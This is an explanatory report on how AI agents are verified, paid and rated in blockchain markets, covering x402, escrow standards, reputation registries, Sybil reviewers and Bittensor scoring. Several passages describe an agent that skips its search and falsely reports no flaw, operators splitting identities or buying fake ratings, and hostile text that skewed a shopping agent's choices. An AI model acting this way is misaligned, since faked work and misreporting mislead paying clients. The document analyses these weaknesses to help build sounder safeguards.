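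Honest re-runs are also less likely to match as a chain gets longer. If each of the three agents gives the same answer on 95% of honest re-runs, and their variations are independent, all three match only 86% of the time. A client that required all three to match exactly would wrongly reject one honest report in seven.

The search would be hard to replay even with a reproducible model, because the database changes. If its maintainers add the flaw on Wednesday, a search on Thursday will find it, and an agent that honestly reported finding no entry for it on Tuesday will appear to have lied. The validator needs a copy of the database as it stood on Tuesday, or a search result that the database signed at the time.

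Zhou requires that somebody can verify each agent's computation, by replay, hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proof. The search agent could run its program in a TEE on a neutral host, or the client could refuse to buy reports that rely on a search agent nobody can check. A validator could then verify the whole chain, though a verified program can still look up the wrong version.

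## Paying agents and dividing rewards by signed record

The client owes the hired agent 10 dollars for the report, and the hired agent owes part of that to its two subcontractors. Signed records can prove who authorised each payment and that the money moved. They do not show whether the report was worth paying for, so a contract that is meant to pay only for good work needs someone to judge the work.

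### Paying inside a web request

HTTP, the protocol that programs use to request web pages, has always had a status code 402, "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. As Allen and colleagues explain, people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Agents decide faster, and their operators can set a spending policy once. The payment protocol x402 puts the old code to work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the usual sequence, which for the library report would run as follows:

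1. The client's agent requests the report from the hired agent's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: 10 dollars in USDC (a token whose issuer keeps it worth one dollar), the ledger to use and the address to pay.
3. The client's agent signs an authorisation for this payment and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the recipient.
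5. The hired agent produces the report.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the ledger and pays the transaction fee, and the 10 dollars move.
7. The server sends the report.

An x402 payment authorisation contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the period in which it is valid, and a nonce that prevents reuse. It does not identify what is being bought. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran x402's reference software and found that a payment meant for one resource could buy a different one at the same price. The substitution failed once the payer also signed a commitment to the request.

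Whichever side goes first bears the risk of a failure. In these tests, two simulated payment failures left the server unpaid for a finished job when it worked first, and two delivery failures left the client with nothing for its money when it paid first. Card customers can dispute a charge, but an x402 payment is effectively irreversible, so a client that discovers the flaw in version 4.2 can only ask the hired agent for a refund.

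Both sides also depend on the facilitator. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handle 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules, and each broke at least one. Some flaws let attackers get services without paying, and others let them steal the facilitator's own funds. The companies acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations.

### Permission to buy

An x402 authorisation shows that the client's agent agreed to pay, but not that the company wanted it to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed purchase mandates. These serve the same purpose as the credential that lets the client's agent spend up to 50 dollars on security reports by Friday.

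An agent with a valid mandate can still choose badly. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which hostile text changed how a prototype shopping agent built on AP2 ranked its options.

| Record | Signed by | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase mandate | The client company | The agent had permission to buy reports within these limits |
| Payment authorisation | The client's agent | The payer agreed to send 10 dollars to this address |
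| Ledger transaction | The facilitator | The 10 dollars moved |
| Report | The hired agent | The holder of this key issued this text |

None of these records provides evidence about whether version 4.2 has a flaw, so a paid invoice is not evidence of sound work. This is not a defect in a payment system, since a card network does not inspect goods either.

### How much agents pay each other

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a low-fee ledger, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The payments totalled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents each. A rougher count for Solana, another ledger, was 49.5 million payments worth 9.0 million dollars.

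Most of the payments on Base are not evidence that agents buy services from strangers. The researchers traced where the payers' money came from and where it went afterwards:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to the same group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
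| Unattributed: the payee is outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in a single campaign in November 2025. Such campaigns are cheap because the facilitator pays the fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about 356,000 dollars, or a quarter of a cent each.

The internal payments are harder to interpret because a company that manages wallets for real customers could leave the same pattern as one inflating its numbers. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade. At least 188,000 dollars reached services in the main x402 catalogue from payers with no visible link to them, and at most 20.3 million dollars was genuine. Proof of payment attached to a rating doesn't establish that the customer was genuine either, because an operator can pay itself and then review its own service.

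### Holding the money until someone approves

To avoid paying for a bad report, the client can put the 10 dollars in escrow, which here means locking them in a smart contract until a condition is met. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for such contracts, define the stages of a job:

1. *Open.* The client creates the job and names the hired agent, a deadline and an evaluator. The parties set the price.
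2. *Funded.* The client locks the 10 dollars in the contract.
3. *Submitted.* The hired agent posts a reference to its work, such as the hash of the report.
4. *Completed, rejected or expired.* If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the hired agent. If the evaluator rejects the work, the client gets its money back. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund.

Once the money is in the contract, the client cannot take it back on its own before the deadline unless the client is also the evaluator, which the draft allows. The hired agent can therefore start work knowing the money exists. But the contract pays after receiving an instruction from the evaluator's account, without examining the report itself.

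The contract could not check the report properly even if the full text were on the ledger, because a smart contract can read only its own ledger and the vulnerability database is stored elsewhere. Someone has to submit a judgement of whether the report is satisfactory, and the contract's guarantee is then only as good as the information that party provides. This is called the oracle problem, after the systems (oracles) that bring outside data to a ledger.

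Oracles can prove where data came from. An ordinary secure web connection can't, because the website and its visitor share the key that protects the data, so the visitor could forge a page and claim that the site sent it. Allen and colleagues describe oracles that prevent this by running the connection inside a TEE or by splitting the key between the visitor and the oracle. With such an oracle, the search agent could prove to the contract that the database listed no flaw in version 4.2 on Tuesday, but not that the database was complete.

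### Choosing a judge

The client knows best what it needs, but it saves 10 dollars by rejecting the report after reading it. If it is the evaluator under ERC-8183, it can also let the deadline pass and collect the refund. An honest client may approve a false "none" because checking it would cost 8 dollars.

A named arbiter has no such reason to reject good work, but both sides have to trust it. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists several ways to corrupt the arrangement. The hired agent could bribe the arbiter, or one operator could secretly run both. An attacker could also register many arbiters to improve the odds that one is chosen, or interfere with the transaction that assigns the arbiter.

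Sun and colleagues tested what an ERC-8183 escrow does when the evaluator fails, using simple document tasks whose results a program could check. When a named account was the evaluator, the contract paid for all 12 unsatisfactory submissions and only 8 of 16 satisfactory ones. The researchers created these failures on purpose, so the figures do not indicate how often real evaluators err, but they do show that the contract itself has no defence against a wrong verdict.

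In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant suggested that evaluators put up a stake and be assigned partly at random, so that a client cannot pick a friendly one. The stake has to exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption, which is easy to arrange for a single 10-dollar report. But somebody still has to establish that a verdict was wrong before the evaluator loses anything.

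Bribery is harder when a committee, rather than a single judge, decides whether work is valid. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes an escrow that pays only after a group of verifiers agrees that the work is valid. Such designs typically tolerate dishonest members as long as they make up less than a third of the group.

Honest members can still make the same mistake. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge one report in ten and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If all three use the same AI model or consult the same incomplete database, they tend to be wrong together, and the majority's error rate stays close to 10%. Having all three repeat the search would also cost 24 dollars, for a report that costs 10.

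No one can bribe an automated test. When the escrow in Sun's experiment required the work to pass an objective check, it paid for none of the 12 unsatisfactory submissions. It still paid for only 8 of the 16 satisfactory ones, because the evaluator could decline to run the check. Once the seller could also run it, the escrow paid for all 16.

Few tasks have a test that captures everything the buyer wants. ERC-8183 allows the evaluator to be a contract that verifies a zero-knowledge proof, but that contract would pay for a false answer as long as the right model had computed it. Catalini and colleagues warn more generally that output can satisfy a buyer's measurements without doing what the buyer intended.

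Buyers can also test agents with cases whose answers are already known. According to Allen and colleagues, buyers on Oraichain, a ledger that supplies AI services to smart contracts, attach test cases to each request, and providers get paid only if they pass enough of them. The library client could mix version 4.2 with versions whose flaws it already knows, which would expose an agent that always answers "none".

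Combining an oracle with an arbiter is probably best for the library report. If the hired agent reports a flaw and cites its database entry, the oracle can confirm that the entry exists and the contract can pay at once. A report of "none" would go to the arbiter, who repeats the search for a random sample of jobs. Most reports would take little effort to settle, but payment for "none" would still depend on the arbiter's honesty and the quality of the database.

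### Splitting the payment among contributors

If the evaluator approves the report, the contract can pay the subcontractors directly. It can identify the agents that took part from their receipts, but it also needs a rule for how much to pay each one.

The simplest rule is to agree on fixed shares in advance, say 4 dollars for the hired agent and 3 for each subcontractor. Story Protocol, a ledger on which creators register their work, pays out agreed royalties this way. Fixed shares leave little to argue about afterwards, but the search agent gets its 3 dollars whether it searched thoroughly or not at all.

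The contract could instead divide the subcontractors' 6 dollars by recorded use. If the receipts show nine calls to the search agent and three to the code-analysis agent, the search agent gets 4.50 dollars and the code-analysis agent 1.50. But the search agent can raise its income by splitting one query into several. The number of calls is also a poor measure of their value, because a single query that finds the flaw may be worth more than the other eleven calls together. Where payment depends on computing time or another resource, Sun and colleagues note that the proofs and attestations they examined do not authenticate how much a task used.

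A network can also have validators score each contribution, as Bittensor does to distribute its newly issued tokens.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, pays each participant for what it adds to the result. Since this depends on who is already there, the rule takes the average over all possible orders of joining:

φ_i = (1/*n*!) × Σ_R [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here φ_i is the payment to participant *i*, *n* is the number of participants, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders *R* in which they can join. *P* is the group that joined before *i* in order *R*, and *v* is the value a group can produce by itself.

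Suppose the report is worth nothing without both the search and the code analysis, and that together they earn the 6 dollars:

| Order of joining | Search agent adds | Code-analysis agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent first | 0 | 6 |
| Code-analysis agent first | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Each agent earns half, which seems fair. Suppose the operator of the code-analysis agent then registers a second identity and divides the work, so that one identity extracts the code and the other compares it with known flaws. Neither part is useful without the other. The three participants can now join in six orders, and whoever joins last adds the full 6 dollars. Each participant is last in two of the six orders, so each earns 2 dollars. The operator with two identities collects 4 dollars, two thirds of the total, for the same work as before. With nine identities, all of them necessary, it would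 collect nine tenths.

The trick works only if every identity is necessary. If the operator registers two identical agents, either of which can do the whole analysis, the search agent's share rises to 4 dollars and the operator's two identities get 1 dollar each. An operator that understands the formula will therefore divide its work rather than duplicate it. The receipts are genuine in both cases. To prevent the trick, the contract would have to treat all of an operator's identities as one participant, which requires knowing who runs them, or go back to fixed shares for each role.

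The formula also requires values that nobody has recorded. To learn what the report would have been worth without the code analysis, someone would have to redo the job without it and judge the result. The formula needs a value for each possible group of subcontractors, and the number of groups, counting the empty one, rises from four with two subcontractors to 1,024 with ten.

In practice, buyers have to use approximations. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for AI model owners who want to pay for training data according to how much it improves their model. Measuring the improvement would normally mean retraining the model, so the protocol scores a small representative sample of the data instead. The score depends on how badly the model predicts the sample, how uncertain its predictions are and how varied the sample is. The calculation takes up to 15 minutes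 for models with millions of parameters, and it works without the seller revealing all its data or the buyer revealing all the model's weights.

The score tends to be higher for data that later improves the model, but false labels can also raise it, because the model predicts them badly. A seller could exploit this, and Wong and colleagues rule it out only by assuming the data is authentic.

The ledger can divide a payment accurately to the millionth of a dollar under whichever rule the parties choose, but the shares depend on somebody's estimate of what each agent contributed. If the evaluator has approved a false "none", the contract will still divide the 10 dollars as precisely, and the search agent that missed the flaw will get its share.

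## Public registries of agent identity and client feedback

Before the client spends 10 dollars on a security report, it would like to know how the agent has served earlier customers. ERC-8004 gives those customers a public place to leave ratings and gives agents a lasting identity that anyone can look up. It has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and has spread quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain markets by October. So far the ratings are a poor guide to quality, because hardly any come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent and most come from accounts that appear to be coordinated.

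### What the registries store

ERC-8004 defines three registries, each a smart contract that exists once per ledger:

| Registry | On the ledger | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner, its payment account, the address of its registration file | The registration file, with the agent's name, description and services |
| Reputation | The client's account, a value, two tags, whether the client has revoked the rating | An optional feedback file, which can name the task and include proof of payment |
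| Validation | The validator, the agent, a hash of the material to check, the verdict | The material itself and the reasons for the verdict |

A satisfied client could rate the hired agent 95 and add the tag "quality". The client can revoke the rating later, though this doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply. The address and hash of the feedback file go into the ledger's event log, which smart contracts cannot read. An escrow contract could therefore look up the rating but not the evidence for it.

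Under *ERC-8004* as drafted in 2025, a rating had to be between 0 and 100, and an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. The deployed contract drops both rules and rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and the owner's authorised operators. The authorisation rule would not have stopped fake reviews, because whoever ran an agent could have used it to authorise their own Sybil identities.

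An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed owners within about two weeks. Some of these transfers may have been platforms handing identities to their users, but someone could also buy a well-rated identity and run a worse model under it.

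The validation registry could record the result of a re-run, a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation, but it has not reached the main networks. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, where developers were still working on the attestation procedure. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no deployment up to 13 May on the three ledgers it studied. 0G Labs (2026) reports that its network joined the official list of deployments in June with only the identity and reputation registries.

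### Most registered agents offer no service

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is the most thorough study of how people use the registries. It covers every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. It also uses the registration and feedback files, transaction fees and data on x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
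| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address for a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the count relies on what agents declare, so fewer may respond to requests.

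Bulk registration explains much of the gap. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents with a usable description share a single template for a trading agent. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. Owners can legitimately reserve an identity for later use, but few who register without a file address ever add one, and those who do usually add it within a day.

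The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum were all registered within eight hours, and Liu could retrieve a readable registration file for only 72 of them.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry offers a function that averages an agent's ratings for whichever clients and tags the caller selects, but it does not store an overall score. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an average can serve as a trust signal only if four conditions hold, and the deployed registry meets none of them.

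1. *The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.* The standard lets reviewers record percentages, yes-or-no answers, response times or revenue in dollars in the same field. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues. If one client rates an agent 90 and another records 1,600 dollars of revenue, the agent's average is 845. Selecting a single tag doesn't always help. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some clients appear to use a scale up to 5 and others a scale up to 100.
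2. *A few dishonest reviewers cannot move the score at will.* With a plain average, a single rating can be enough.
3. *Each rating reflects a real interaction.* On Ethereum 98.7% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, on BNB Smart Chain 100%, and on Base 99.3%.
4. *Manipulating the score costs more than it can earn.* The median fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

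Reviewers might have used the agents without saying so in their feedback files. To test this, the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had sent anyone a transfer of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test does not rule out that the others used the agents they rated, because some may have paid in another way or used a free service.

The study estimated a manipulator's potential gain from the payments each agent had received. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past revenue is only a rough guide to the profit from a fake review. In the library case, however, an operator that skips the search would save 4 dollars on a single sale, enough to pay for almost 1,500 ratings on Base.

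If ratings measured quality, agents that score well on one ledger should tend to score well on another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. But nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so those scores varied too little to show much correlation, and reviewers on the two ledgers use different tags.

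### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to equal *t*. One more rating, *x*, changes the mean to (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* gives

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000, which the contract would accept because it allows values down to −10^38.

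Capping ratings at a maximum *M* prevents this, but the attacker can submit several top ratings instead. After *k* of them the mean is (*nm* + *kM*)/(*n* + *k*), which is at least *t* when

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*M* − *t*).

Suppose the hired agent has ten ratings with a mean of 80, the maximum rating is 100, and clients hire only agents with a mean of at least 90. To reach 90, its operator needs 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 top ratings, which cost 2.7 cents on Base. Lowering a competitor's mean can be cheaper. If the competitor has ten ratings with a mean of 95, a single zero lowers it to 86.

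Most agents have only a few ratings, so attackers rarely need to add as many as ten. On each ledger, the median agent in the study needed one extra top rating to reach a score of 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. These figures cover only tags whose ratings appeared to use a scale from 0 to 100.

The median is the usual remedy for extreme values, because a single rating of −155,000 counts no more than a single rating of 0. To control it, an attacker needs roughly as many ratings as the honest clients have submitted. Whether that is harder than moving the mean depends on the starting point. For an agent with ten identical honest ratings:

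| Each honest rating | Top ratings needed for a mean of 90 | Top ratings needed for a median of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 11 |

The median is much harder to manipulate than the mean for an agent just below the threshold, but easier to manipulate for a bad agent. In all three cases the attack costs less than 10 cents on Base, so a better formula helps only if fake ratings are scarce or expensive.

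### Reviewers with a common source of money

An owner who wants to rate its own agent can do so from a new account, but someone has to send that account some of the ledger's currency to pay fees. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses these transfers to look for Sybil identities. It traces each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. It flags reviewers whose trails lead to the same source, even if they were active on different ledgers. It does not count a link where the first funder was a smart contract.

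| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A claimed proof of payment made no difference to these rates. On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of records that claimed a payment and the same share of records with no evidence.

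Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The increase on Ethereum is consistent with operators promoting their own agents. The flagged ratings on BNB Smart Chain look more like the output of programs that rate agents in bulk.

### Innocent reasons for shared funding

Two reviewers can share a first funder without knowing each other. When customers of an exchange withdraw currency to new accounts, the exchange often sends it to thousands of them from a single account. The study excludes smart contracts but describes no exclusion for exchanges, whose accounts are usually ordinary ones. Tracing the money back through several steps can group even more unrelated people, such as those who got currency from different friends but whose money came from the same exchange. A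 platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees would also make its users look like one group.

Accounts under shared control can still give honest ratings. In Liu's data, one account wrote 645 of the 980 ratings, nearly all under the tags "liveness" and "trust". It appears to belong to an automated service that checks whether agents respond. If such a service used several accounts, the funding test would flag them even if every rating were accurate.

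The test can also miss real Sybil identities if an operator funds each account through a different exchange or through a smart contract. On Base, the researchers traced transactions through one such contract to the account that controlled it. That account had funded 80 reviewers, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the reviewers then became inactive.

Nobody knows how many of the flagged reviewers are innocent. Comparing them with ordinary accounts would help, but the study does not report what share of those the same test flags. If most people on Base get their first funds from a few exchanges, a high rate among reviewers would be weak evidence of wrongdoing.

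The evidence of coordination is stronger for the largest groups, because their members also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of these ratings had the value 70. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce that pattern. For a smaller group without such a pattern, shared funding is only a reason for suspicion. The flagged shares are therefore best read as estimates of how much feedback might be coordinated. The findings about missing evidence, mixed scales and the low cost of a rating do not depend on the funding test.

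### The designers left scoring to others

The drafts of *ERC-8004* suggest that users were not meant to trust a plain average of client ratings. The first draft, from August 2025, predicted that scoring "will likely occur off-chain". A later draft warned that Sybil identities could distort an unfiltered summary, and described the standard's contribution as making signals public in a common format. Specialised services were expected to rate the reviewers and compute better scores from the raw records. The deployed function for averages therefore requires callers to list the clients whose ratings they want to include.

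Some services have begun to assess client feedback themselves. An explorer from QuickNode (2026) penalises feedback from accounts with little history, and the company argues that no single policy against Sybil identities would suit every use. Helixa does not use the average feedback score on the ledger and computes its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base.

This is a fair defence of the standard as a shared format, since a client buying medical advice probably wants different filters from one ordering pizza. But an outside service starts from the same records, and if it discards the suspicious ones on Base, 87% of rated agents have no score left. Labelling those agents "unrated" is accurate but does not help the client choose. The expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist during the study. Attackers can also get around filters. If a service trusts only accounts older than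 six months, they can create accounts now and use them once they are old enough. A client that relies on the service's score also has to trust the service, which is the kind of intermediary the registry was meant to make unnecessary.

### Ratings tied to payments

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several changes to the standard, some of them mainly technical. A list of approved tags would give each tag a unit and a range, and a standard test would hide agents that have no working registration file. The registry's own summary would use a median or discard extreme values, and would limit each reviewer's contribution; on Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

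Another proposal is to require proof that the reviewer paid the agent. The registry would have to verify the payment, since the proof in today's feedback files is only a claim. This is difficult because in 668 of the 669 Base records that cite an x402 payment, the money went into one shared escrow contract, so the payment alone does not show which agent eventually received it.

Even a verified payment is weak evidence if the operator can pay itself. With the x402 fee of about a quarter of a cent, the hired agent's operator could send the same 10 dollars back and forth until it had made 100 purchases. That would create 1,000 dollars of sales and 100 paid reviews for about 50 cents, including the cost of the ratings. Weighting reviews by the amount paid would not help, because the operator gets the money back each time. Some of each payment has to go where the operator cannot recover it. If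 a marketplace kept 5% of each sale, the 100 fake purchases would cost 50 dollars.

The study also suggests that reviewers put up a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that a deposit offers little security without a way to settle disputes, and that a single built-in rule would not suit the wide range of uses. As with staked evaluators, somebody would still have to establish whether version 4.2 had a flaw.

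The registry could filter Sybil identities by default. It would group reviewers by funding or by verified identity, limit each group's influence, and stop anyone in an owner's funding group from rating that owner's agents. Grouping by funding would make mistakes. Thousands of customers of one exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence, while an attacker who used 50 exchanges would have the influence of 50 reviewers. Verified identity is more reliable, but it excludes reviewers who cannot or will not reveal who they are.

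### Limits on trust passed between identities

AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, limits the total amount of money that honest clients can have at risk with Sybil identities, but does not try to detect those identities. Each participant trusts others with fixed amounts of money, and a client can pay a stranger only through a chain of participants who trust one another.

Suppose the client trusts an auditor up to 50 dollars, and the auditor trusts the hired agent up to 20. An order for a 10-dollar report then goes as follows:

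1. The client finds a path to the hired agent, here through the auditor, with at least 10 dollars of unused trust on each link.
2. A smart contract checks the path, transfers the payment and reserves 10 dollars on both links. Other orders cannot use the reserved amount.
3. The client later gives feedback. If it is positive or neutral, the contract releases the reserved trust. If it is negative, the contract removes that trust permanently.

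The client does not get its money back after a bad report, but its loss reduces how much others can lose. After two complaints, the auditor's link to the hired agent falls to zero, so nobody can pay the agent through it.

The operator would gain nothing by creating 1,000 new identities that trust one another without limit, because every payment from an honest client still has to cross a link from an honest participant to a dishonest one. The most that honest clients can have at risk at any time is the sum of the trust on those links. In the paper's example, there are two such links of 10 dollars each, so the limit is 20 dollars however many identities the operator creates.

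A malicious buyer could try to use up the trust between honest participants by ordering through their links and then complaining. AgentValve makes this expensive because buyers gain trust from honest sellers' side of the network only by paying those sellers and giving positive feedback. It also limits the length of paths. With a maximum of four links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest participants.

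Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions and on artificial data. With up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, as the design guarantees. Approving a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents. That is at most about 2% of the price of the library report, but between an eighth and two thirds of the average 32-cent x402 payment.

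The guarantee also depends on where the trust starts. AgentValve begins with a set of participants that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new provider pays a fee to get its first link from one of them. Somebody has to choose this set, so the market is not entirely open. If an honest participant trusts a stranger too much, the limit rises accordingly.

### Honest clients can be wrong

Even if all these remedies worked, and every rating came from a different, honest client that had paid for a report, clients would still struggle to identify careless agents. This is because a client that receives a false "none" usually doesn't know it is false.

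Take again an agent that never searches for flaws and a careful one that misses 5% of them, with one library version in ten flawed. Clients discover half of all false reports and score those 0. They score all other reports 100.

| | Never searches | Searches properly |
|---|---|---|
| False reports per 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| False reports that clients discover | 50 | 2.5 |
| Mean rating | 95 | 99.75 |
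| Median rating | 100 | 100 |

Both agents clear a threshold of 90. The mean distinguishes them only after many ratings. The average rated agent on Base has about four, and with four ratings the agent that never searches has an 81% chance of a perfect record. Using the median protects against fake ratings, but it never distinguishes the two agents because it also ignores the rare true complaints, which contain all the useful information.

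Timing makes this worse, because clients usually rate a service when they receive it but may not discover a flaw until months later. Both agents would get 100 from every client at delivery. Clients can revoke their ratings when they learn of the flaw, but they gain nothing from doing so, and some will have forgotten the purchase.

Collecting more ratings does not help when clients share a mistake. For example, clients who all consult the same incomplete database will tend to make the same errors.

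AgentValve has the same weakness, because it detects bad reports only through feedback. If each client is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust for the next client. The hired agent could then use its 20-dollar link to sell 100 false reports one after another and collect 1,000 dollars, although no more than 10 dollars would be at risk at any one time.

Ratings would be more informative if clients checked some reports before rating them. A client that repeats one search in twenty, at 8 dollars each, pays an average of 40 cents per report. If it publishes ratings only for the reports it has checked, and its searches find every flaw, the agent that never searches would average 90 and the careful agent 99.5. But other clients can read these ratings without sharing the cost, so each has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

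## Stake-weighted scoring of work in Bittensor

Bittensor is a network in which AI models compete for newly issued tokens. It pays validators to do the checking that each client would rather leave to other clients, and the validators' scores determine who gets the tokens. Validators earn more when their scores agree with those of validators who together hold at least half of the stake. This rule limits what a small dishonest group can gain, but it also makes copying other validators' scores profitable and does not ensure that the majority is right.

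### Subnets, miners and validators

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text, collecting data or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 of them in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Miners do the work, and validators send them tasks and score the results. The subnet's owner writes the rules for both. The network issues tokens to each subnet, with 41% going to the miners, 41% to the validators and 18% to the owner. Because these tokens come from the network rather than from customers, miners can earn them before anyone buys what they produce.

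Some networks can measure work with a formula. A storage network, for example, can require cryptographic proof that a participant still holds a file. Bittensor's documentation of its scoring rule, *Yuma Consensus*, explains why this approach fails for generated text or images. The value of such output is partly a matter of opinion, and validators give miners different tasks, so even honest validators disagree. A group of validators can therefore overrate its own miners and present the scores as honest disagreement.

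### Yuma Consensus step by step

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Its score for one miner is called a weight. About every 72 minutes, the ledger's software combines the weights as follows, where *S_i* is validator *i*'s share of the stake and *W_ij* is its weight on miner *j*:

1. *Find the cap.* For each miner, the cap *C_j* is the highest weight that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support. A validator supports a weight if it gave the miner that much or more. The usual κ is 0.5, which makes the cap a stake-weighted median.
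2. *Clip.* Any weight above the cap counts only as the cap: *V_ij* = min(*W_ij*, *C_j*).
3. *Add up.* The miner's total is *R_j* = Σ_i *S_i* × *V_ij*.
4. *Pay the miners.* Each gets a share *I_j* of the miners' tokens in proportion to its total.
5. *Compute the bonds.* A validator's bond with a miner is its share of the stake-weighted support for that miner. The calculation uses the weight (1 − β)*W_ij* + β*V_ij*. With the default β of 1, support above the cap counts for nothing.
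6. *Smooth the bonds.* The new bond is typically 10% of the value just computed and 90% of the previous bond. A validator that recognises a good miner early therefore keeps an advantage for a while.
7. *Pay the validators.* Each earns the sum of its bonds, multiplied by the miners' shares: *D_i* = Σ_j *B_ij* × *I_j*.

Suppose one subnet produces vulnerability reports like the one in the library case, and three validators score two miners:

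| | Validator 1 | Validator 2 | Validator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stake | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Weight on miner A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weight on miner B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only validator 3 supports a weight of 0.9 for miner A, and it has a quarter of the stake. Validators 2 and 3 both support 0.3, and together they have 0.60, so the cap is 0.3. Miner A's total falls from

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.41

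to

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26.

Miner B's cap is 0.7, and its total falls only from 0.59 to 0.55. Miner A therefore gets 0.26 / 0.81 = 32% of the miners' tokens instead of 41%.

Clipping reduces validator 3's earnings more than those of miner A, the miner it scored highest. If the weights stay the same until the bonds settle, validators 1, 2 and 3 earn 44%, 43% and 12% of the tokens paid to validators. Without clipping, each would earn its share of the stake, which is 25% for validator 3. Validator 3 earns less because it put 0.9 of its score on miner A, and clipping removed 0.6 of that.

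Suppose the weights stay the same but validator 3 has a majority, with stakes of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. Validator 3 now has enough stake to support its weight of 0.9 for miner A by itself, so that weight counts in full and the miner's total is 0.605. For miner B, the highest weight with enough support is 0.1. Miner A gets 86% of the miners' tokens. Validators 1 and 2 have 45% of the stake but earn only 22% of the validators' tokens, because most of their weight went to miner B and no longer counts. If all three validators add their earnings to their stakes, validator 3's majority grows.

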